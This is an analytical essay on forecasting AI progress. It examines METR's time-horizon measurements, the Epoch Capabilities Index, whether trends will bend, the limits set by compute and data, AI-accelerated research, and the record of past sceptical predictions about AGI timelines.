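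METR's data are also a weak basis for forecasts about work that has to be right nearly every time. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and fewer than one in a hundred could be faulty. The 80% figures are also disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that METR overstates them about tenfold because it treats every task as if it had the typical difficulty for its length. Barry found that fitting other curves to the same data could double the 80% horizon.

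The November update tested some of what the earlier tasks had missed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were therefore failing at some jobs that depend on judgement in the same month that METR reported a horizon of about a week.

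AI companies' own records show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google give their models internally. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate is about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. The gap is much smaller for the 50% horizon. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help.

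The comparison is less damaging to METR than the ratios suggest, because METR didn't measure the 26.7-hour figure, which is an estimate from another index. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible as specified. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon, however capable it was. But real work also includes badly specified requests, and a good employee notices them and asks for clarification. The internal figures are a better guide to how much work AI can take over now, though METR's fixed tasks are better for comparing models.

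### Equal ratios are not equal gains

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same improvement as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether that is right. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that could bend wherever the data required but never slope downwards:

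log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. They fitted this model to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, and also built a fuller version that estimates a separate difficulty for each task.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A small improvement in ability was therefore enough to move a model from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, and much of the apparent leap from 4 minutes to 15 in the GPT-4 years required little improvement. The step from 30 minutes to five hours required much more.

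Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks they had not used to fit them. The models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the finding is little reason to doubt the horizons of 2026.

Their other result is more favourable to METR. When they plotted each AI's ability, α, without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). AI's ability on these tasks has therefore risen steadily, but the conversion into hours remains doubtful, especially beyond the longest task. The forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes that tasks between 30 and 167 hours form neither another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, nor an unusually steep one, though they might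 form either.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to avoid relying on a single set of tasks is to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with a statistical method similar to the one used by Nguyen and Fithian. Anson Ho and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope s, so that

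expected score = σ(s_b(C_m − D_b))

The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. It can also track progress for longer than a single benchmark can, because Epoch can add harder tests when models solve the old ones.

Epoch's index is hard to interpret because it has no natural unit. Epoch sets the scale by giving chosen models fixed scores, much as the Celsius scale gives fixed values to the freezing and boiling points of water. A ten-point increase doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work, and a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the capability. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret but depends on one family of tasks.

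Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the ECI combines 37 benchmarks and that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. METR's data show a speed-up at about the same time, which makes it less likely that either result is due to the testers' choice of tasks. But the two speed-ups are not independent evidence of faster progress in general, because both series cover many of the same models, and developers have put great effort into the coding and mathematics that benchmarks tend to measure.

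The choice of benchmarks still affects the measured rate of progress. Todd reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. When outside analysts converted the result to Epoch's scale, Mythos was on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics counts for more in Epoch's.

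A high ECI score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The premise that leads to AGI

To get from any of these lines to a date for AGI, a forecaster needs a bridge premise with two parts:

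- The measured quantity will keep growing at the assumed rate until it reaches some value H.
- Any system that reaches H on the measured tasks will also be able to do nearly all other cognitive work, as reliably as skilled people do it.

Past data bear on the first part, but the second depends largely on judgement about work that nobody has measured. Forecasters disagree widely about H. One might choose a working month, since few office tasks run longer without feedback from a colleague. Moss calculates dates for a horizon of 125 years, which is about 14 doublings from 16 hours in working time. At 105 days per doubling, this moves the date from spring 2027 for a working month to spring 2030. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because no task that people can do would be too long for it. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so on that view either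 growth has to become faster than exponential at some point or the forecaster needs a different measure.

Another approach is to estimate how much work lies within the horizon. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does this for AI research. This requires an assumption about how task lengths are distributed, and the paper uses a Pareto tail, in which the share of tasks longer than h is proportional to h^(−k). The result depends heavily on k. In an example with invented numbers, half of all tasks are longer than 16 hours, and a job counts as automated when only a tenth of its tasks remain out of reach. If k is 1, the horizon has to grow fivefold, to 80 hours, which takes 8 months at 105 days per doubling. If k is 0.3, it has to grow more than 200-fold, to about 3,400 hours, which takes 27 months. The calculation also counts a task as automated once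 the AI succeeds half the time, a standard far too low for most employers.

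## When a trend should be expected to bend

No quantity grows exponentially for ever, so anyone who extends METR's trend line to tasks that take a working month or longer is assuming that it will not flatten first. Sceptics often reply that every exponential turns out to be the start of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. They are right in the long run, but a forecaster needs to know when the levelling off will start, and early data from such a curve contain almost no information about that.

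### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. The curve reaches half its ceiling at time m, the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Long before m, the curve is almost the same as an exponential:

f(t) ≈ K·e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

The ceiling K and the inflection point m appear here only in the product K·e^(−rm). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves that product unchanged, so the early data would look the same. A ceiling a thousand times as high would also fit if the inflection point came only about ten doubling times later. Early data can therefore give a good estimate of the growth rate r but barely constrain the ceiling.

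The two curves also separate slowly. A logistic curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the matching exponential, and at the inflection point it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. METR's measurements are too rough to show gaps of that size for any one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three doublings wide. Forecasters would need results from several models released well after the bend to be confident it had happened.

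A trend can also bend because of the unit used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI needed little extra ability to get from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, so a chart of task length in hours can steepen or flatten while ability rises at a constant rate.

### A curve that put the bend in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. It put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put it far in the future. The paper's sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

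That comparison is weak evidence of a bend. Both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, and a sigmoid with a distant inflection point is practically an exponential, so a sigmoid fitted the same way can hardly fit worse. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself and scored both curves on that measure, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. With horizons in minutes, a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon adds 576 to the squared error, but a tenfold miss on a six-second horizon adds less than 1. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the years of growth from seconds to minutes hardly count. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

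Later models provided a better test of the logistic fit. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve could not rise much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had a measured horizon of about five hours in January, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February. METR had changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but dividing Opus 4.6's figure by 1.55 still leaves nearly eight hours. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a week.

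METR's original seven-month doubling time was also too long. Starting from Opus 4.5, it implies a horizon of about 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is inside the measured interval but well below the central estimate. So the sigmoid's failure doesn't show that the original exponential was right.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they were offering a plausible alternative and "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", so it would be unfair to score the June 2025 date as a failed prediction. But they also wrote in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and their fit could not establish that.

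### Progress from successive breakthroughs

The more useful part of the paper is a second model, which treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the base model's ability, and R is the contribution of training it to reason at length, which is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Because the two multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing after the base model has levelled off, and a chart of the total may look like one smooth exponential. The fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning.

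Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows until the last inflection point and then stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. Before that point, the product's growth rate falls by roughly the same amount each time one component matures. On this account, METR's line can continue only if researchers keep finding new components, so extending it means assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming about as often as before. That assumption may be reasonable, but a close fit to past horizons does not test it, because it concerns future discoveries.

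Growth in METR's data has sped up, rather than gradually slowing as in the simple version of the theorem. The doubling time is 196 days over the whole series but 89 days for models since 2024. New components must have either arrived faster than old ones ran out or had larger effects.

Anthropic has since released data that bear on the base-model component. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which is the average prediction error that pretraining lowers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, although their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. This is the pattern that Ge and colleagues describe, in which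 the base stays flat and the gains come from later training. The loss may have stayed flat simply because the three models shared a base.

The plateau then ended. Anthropic's loss had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model from November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds a similar change at OpenAI, whose models' loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A single sigmoid cannot speed up again after its inflection point, so the base-model "component" was probably several technologies, some of which had hardly begun to contribute.

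### A default for trends nobody understands

Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranks the Wharton team's curve first in a mock hall of fame for trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. He argues more broadly that knowing a trend will eventually bend is no reason to expect it to bend now. In his view, forecasters who understand what drives a trend should model the causes, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people an infection can still reach. When the causes are unknown, his default is Lindy's law, which he also used to estimate when the next big breakthrough might come.

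To derive its formula, suppose the trend will last L years in total and has lasted T so far. The elapsed fraction is u = T/L. If the present is a random point in the trend's life, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as u being greater than T/(T + t). The probability is

P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander counts seven years of AI scaling, from 2019 to 2026. The chance that the trend ends within the next two years is then 2/(2 + 7), or 22%. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993.

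A 22% chance of a bend within two years is high enough to matter for any plan. It also fits the Wharton paper's modest claim that a plateau was plausible.

The rule is sensitive to the start date, as these calculations for 2026 show:

| Counting from | Years so far | Chance of a change within two years | Chance of no change for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 76% |
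| The first GPT, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% | 64% |
| The start of METR's series, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 58% |
| METR's faster trend, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 29% |

Forecasts that reach a working month within a year or so use the faster rate, so the last row applies to them. By Alexander's rule, that rate had only an even chance of lasting two more years.

The rule also doesn't indicate whether a trend will slow down or speed up. Alexander applies it to the time until a mysterious trend "changes shape", which can include getting steeper, as METR's did in 2024. To estimate the chance of a slowdown, a forecaster has to decide separately how to divide the 22% or the 50% between the two directions.

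The present is also not obviously a random point in a trend's life. People start arguing about a trend when it has become dramatic or when a lot of money depends on it, and both may be more common late in its life. If so, the rule makes trends look more durable than they are. Knowledge of a trend's causes should also sometimes override the rule. For example, if the share of homes with internet access has risen for 20 years and reached 95%, it cannot keep rising at that rate for another 20.

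### Trends that held and trends that broke

Alexander's best example is solar power. He shows a series of official forecasts in which new installations level off, while actual installations kept rising. (He credits them to a "World Energy Organization", but "WEO" stands for the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report.) The agency's main scenario included only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so it was not quite a forecast, though many readers used it as one. The scenario also left out a known cause of growth. Each doubling of the number of panels ever made had cut their price by about a fifth, and lower prices brought in more buyers.

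The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates, repeatedly projecting that steep declines in some countries would soon level off. South Korea's rate kept falling until 2023, when it reached 0.72 children per woman, and rose slightly in 2024. Alexander chose both cases because the people who predicted a bend were wrong, so the cases show that this mistake happens but not how often.

Alexander's third case, the official airspeed record, did flatten. The record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling about every 11 years, and nobody has broken it since. A forecaster using Lindy's law in 1976 would have given even odds that the trend would last another 70 years. Alexander's explanation is that the last type of engine had reached its limit and no government or company wanted to pay for the next. Someone who knew about engines and budgets could have made a much better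 forecast than one based on Lindy's law.

Computer clock speeds rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004 and have less than doubled since. Engineers had been able to shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power. When that stopped working, faster chips overheated, so designers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing per chip kept growing. Whether the trend broke depends on whether a forecaster cared about clock speed or total computing per chip.

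The most spectacular failure concerns a trend that had been accelerating. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reported in *Science* that about 2,000 years of estimates of world population fitted, very nearly, the formula

N = C / (2026.87 − t)

Here t is the date and C is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth is faster than exponential and the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. That day was three weeks ago, and about 8.3 billion people were alive. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, within about a decade of the paper, and then fell because people had fewer children. Lindy's law would have put the chance of a change within ten years at 10/2,010, or 0.5%.

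The trends that broke each depended on a specific factor that people could have examined separately, such as heat in a chip or the number of children per family. AI progress also depends on such factors.

### Money, chips and power

Money is the input with the clearest limit. Suppose spending on AI computing is 1% of the world's economic output and triples every year. Within five years it would exceed the entire output. The 1% is hypothetical, but starting from 0.1% would add only about two years. Spending growth near that rate must therefore slow by the early 2030s.

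Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support more spending. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 covered by the data.

AI companies also depend on investors. In the autumn Anthropic went public in what Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) calls a "blockbuster IPO".

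If investors lost confidence, companies would pay more to raise money, but they could still finish projects they had already paid for. Data centres usually take more than a year to plan and build, so a funding shortage that began in late 2026 would mainly reduce the computing power available from 2028. The risk of such a shortage is therefore a reason to expect the trend to slow later, but a poor reason to expect it to slow in the next twelve months.

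Chip and power supplies also take time to expand. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. With cooling and networking, a current AI chip uses one to two kilowatts, so a million of them need as much electricity as one or two large nuclear reactors produce.

These limits may not bind soon, because Kaplan's figures suggest that a better model does not necessarily need a much larger training run. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have contributed more to recent gains than computing power has. He expects that a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run.

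A shortage of chips would still hurt AI research, because companies need computing to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for the field. The limit is now the total computing a company can use, rather than the size of one training run.

### Data and algorithms

If algorithms are the main source of progress, a forecaster needs to know where the improvements come from and whether they can continue. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of publicly known designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer designs reached a given score with 3.7 times less compute, and the newer data with 12 times less. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

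Much of what people call algorithmic progress may therefore be better data. Patel and Han worry that this source of progress could run out, because there is only one internet and developers can filter its text only so many times. Models can generate new training text, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works. Their largest runs also used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. They expect selecting data carefully to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from nearly everything.

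Reinforcement learning gave developers a gain that they cannot repeat with as little extra compute. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, and most of the difference comes from training o1 to reason. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5.

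On this reasoning, the fast trend that began in 2024 should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. It had not slowed by November, when Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons and the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. The evidence from inside companies is less clear. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, though four months is a short period.

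Some algorithmic improvements do little in small models and a lot in large ones. If companies could no longer increase their computing, they would stop gaining access to new improvements like these, and algorithmic progress would also slow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure algorithmic progress. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle how large it is.

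### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a trend to steepen is that AI now does part of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

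Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence is also compatible with smaller estimates. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate, though the internal models count against that. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user shows that the full series also fits a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one.

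More recent figures do not show a slowdown. The unreleased models that Kaplan disclosed scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. This growth is somewhat faster than METR's fitted trend of 29 points a year, but there are only three models, and they may differ in size.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study.) Suppose that growth in computing and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If their output depends equally on labour and computing, in the form

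output = √(labour × computing)

then tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and about ten once she allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve. That agreement is weak support, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

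Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how strongly better AI improves the next AI. In the simplest model,

dA/dt = c · A^φ

where A is the capability of the AI that does the research and c is a constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential, and if it is less than 1, the growth rate falls over time. Von Foerster's population formula has a φ of 2, and it fitted for centuries until the link between more people and more births weakened. An AI feedback loop could weaken in the same way if researchers had plenty of AI labour but too few chips for their experiments.

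Davidson (2026) looks for signs of such a bottleneck in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in computing rules out the strongest version, in which extra labour makes hardly any difference. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always thought more likely. He concludes that AI will automate its own research sooner than he expected, but that progress after that "could go either way".

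AI companies may also slow the trend deliberately. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At 105 days per doubling, six weeks is only 0.4 of a doubling. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a much stronger constraint, in which each company would stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss alone would be a poor one, partly because it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. If companies adopted and kept to such limits, the trend could flatten while every technical input was still growing.

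## Burden of proof and the record of past forecasts

Past data cannot show when a capability trend will change, so sceptics and trend forecasters argue about who bears the burden of proof. Many sceptics say that AGI would be an extraordinary event and that people have wrongly predicted it since the 1960s, so anyone who expects it soon needs extraordinary evidence. Trend forecasters answer that AI has improved steadily for years, so anyone who expects the improvement to stop has to say why and when. In a forecast, the burden of proof amounts to a starting probability, so most of the argument is about what that probability should be. The lower it is, the more evidence a forecaster needs to reach a high probability.

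### Who has to argue first

Fisher and Severini put the burden of proof on people who expect AGI. They say these people must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that history works in much the same way over the long run, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. That is a heavy burden for someone predicting the next century. A forecast for 2030 requires much less, because the trend has to last only a few more years and defining AGI by the work it can do lets people recognize it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

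The opposite view, that the burden of proof is now on those who doubt continued progress, appears in a comment on *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post that criticized forecasts based on METR's time horizons. The commenter argued that AI research had gone in about five years from machines that could not talk to machines that could talk, write programs and give advice, and that people who expected more of the same were only projecting what they had seen.

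Some trend forecasters argue that theirs is now the cautious position. Sceptics could once dismiss early dates as speculation because the forecasts relied on loose analogies. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, for example, compared the computing used to train AI with estimates of the computing done by a human brain. Its median date was about 2052, but reasonable changes to the assumptions moved it by decades. Extrapolating task horizons and company revenue requires fewer assumptions. They argue that late forecasts are now the speculative ones, because they require growth to slow sharply for some reason that has not yet appeared.

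Critics reply that a trend is no basis for a forecast unless we know what causes it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. The trend can't last six more years, because revenue would then reach $2.7 quadrillion, 24 times the present output of the world economy. But even three more years of it would matter. Revenue would reach $9 trillion, about 8% of world output, and it is hard to see how a company could earn that much unless its AI did a large share of the world's office work.

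### A starting probability from seventy years of trying

Holden Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much early research on AI forecasting. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look very unlikely. If a founder says that a start-up will be the next Google, the natural comparison is with the huge number of start-ups that were not. Once someone states the comparison, others can ask whether it is the right one.

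One way to set the burden of proof for AI is to compare this century with others. Karnofsky thought there was a 15–30% chance that this century would be the most important in history, but a century picked at random might have only a 1 in 100,000 chance. He replies that this century is unusual because the world economy has grown more in the past 200 years than in all earlier history.

Forecasts can also be compared with economic growth, which has been a few per cent a year for two centuries. AI that automated research might raise it to 100%, and Karnofsky considers this contrast a good reason to doubt that such AI will arrive before 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up, and one model that extends the whole record reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Whether the default forecast is steady or explosive growth therefore depends on how much of the record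 the forecaster includes.

The most useful comparison is with earlier attempts to build AGI. Suppose that the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, and that before anyone had tried, a reasonable person would have put the chance of success in the first year at 1/k. By a standard extension of Laplace's rule for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow, the chance of success within the next n years, after N years of failure, is

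P = n / (N + n + k − 1)

With k = 1 this is the same as Lindy's law. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, N is now 70, which gives these chances of AGI in the next ten years:

| Initial chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

Nobody can measure k, so the calculation doesn't give a single default. But it does rule out the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for decades and failed. Seventy years is a short time to have worked on a problem that might take anything from a few decades to a few thousand years. The report Karnofsky relies on also measures effort by researchers and computing, which have grown so quickly that the next decade may contain a large part of all the effort ever made. Its best guess, using information up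 to 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

These figures leave out everything learned about AI since 1956. To reach even odds, a forecaster who starts at 1% needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, while one who starts at 12% needs evidence that is about seven times as likely. Evidence of either strength is possible, so a sceptic who starts at 1% still has to look at the evidence.

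### Which past cases are comparable

The AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi argued about this in 2025. Demski gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, gave a chance of under 4% that the AI companies' current research would produce AGI by that date. He reasons that a general intelligence probably needs several deep ideas about how to learn and think, and that there is only weak evidence that researchers already have most of them. He thinks someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing should spread the probability of AGI over many decades. Tsvi agrees that AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, but asks why anyone should expect this to extend to truly creative ones.

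Demski compares the situation to water rising behind a dam. The water was once an inch deep, but after years of exponential growth it is several feet deep. One observer worries about a flood. The other says that the dam is very high, and that it would be a great coincidence to be alive just as the water reached the top. Demski thinks the dam doesn't look so tall. The analogy represents the dispute fairly, because both observers accept the measurements of the water but neither has measured the dam's height.

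Much of the gap arises because they compare the missing ideas to different things. Tsvi compares them to great scientific insights, which most researchers never have and a lucky one has once, so he would not expect ten times as much free time to produce ten times as many. Demski compares them to improvements in software, where steady work often makes a program ten or a hundred times faster. Demski also asks why the past decade of AI progress should not be the comparison, and Tsvi answers that this progress was on something else.

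An onlooker in the debate argues that optimists can't justify confidence by suggesting a repair for each weakness sceptics name, because language models probably have other weaknesses that nobody has named yet. Demski replies that researchers who miss a weakness can try again. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but not necessarily by 2030, because each attempt takes time.

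The two comparisons make different predictions. Tsvi cited models' poor performance on novel problems, and Demski agreed at the time that models' attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a basic error. The proofs of autumn 2026 have removed most of that evidence. Tsvi also pointed out that models need much more data than people do, which is still true.

### Believing and taking precautions

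How much evidence someone needs also depends on what they intend to do with the conclusion. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability p of needing it satisfies

p > C / L

If the loss is 50 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold for taking it is 2%. A person who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 can support the precaution and still correctly say that AGI by 2030 is very unlikely. Tsvi, for example, expects AGI later than most people in the debate, but he thinks everyone should immediately stop trying to build it because he considers even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone far too high.

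Other decisions call for stronger evidence. Someone who puts their savings into AI shares loses money if progress stalls, so they need good evidence that the trend will continue. Someone else might reasonably decline to invest and still want governments to prepare for AGI.

The formula gives no reason to believe that p is any higher. It also assumes that the precaution would work and that C includes all its downsides, though people often leave some out. The 2025 critic of METR-based forecasts pointed out that people who act as if AGI is almost certain before 2030 may neglect their careers and lose credibility if the alarm is false. Fisher and Severini describe a larger downside, which is that when governments and companies believe AGI is inevitable, each wants to build it first, and this speeds up development. Treating AGI as imminent "to be safe" can therefore increase the danger. Plans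 that would be useful on any timeline, such as testing models before release, carry much less of this risk.

### What sceptics predicted

The other main argument about where to start is based on past forecasts. The best-known sceptical forecast is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Read as a prediction that AI based on neural networks would soon stop improving, it was badly wrong. Marcus says he meant something narrower. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", and he stood by its concerns in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. The narrower claim has held up so far, because developers added reasoning and tools to larger models. But it had no date, so nobody could have used it in 2022 to predict how good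 AI would be in 2026.

Marcus has since made predictions that others can check. In June 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Marcus had proposed five tests, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check. He predicted that AI would pass no more than two by the end of 2029. Musk did not take the bet. By early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two by that deadline.

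*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a later bet, still open, between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. It lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20/22, or 91%. The bet is therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but weak evidence of Marcus's, since Marcus would gain on average even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of passing. An early snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

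The 2025 critic of METR-based forecasts thought that AGI would probably arrive between the mid-2030s and 2040. In the comments, the critic said that if AGI were coming before 2030, Claude would be better at the video game Pokémon, models would have made some novel discoveries, and METR's results would hold up. All three happened over the next year, and the critic added a note at the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" This is a good way to hold a sceptical view, because the critic had said in advance what evidence would count. The note doesn't show that AGI will come before 2030, but the critic had good reason to consider it more likely.

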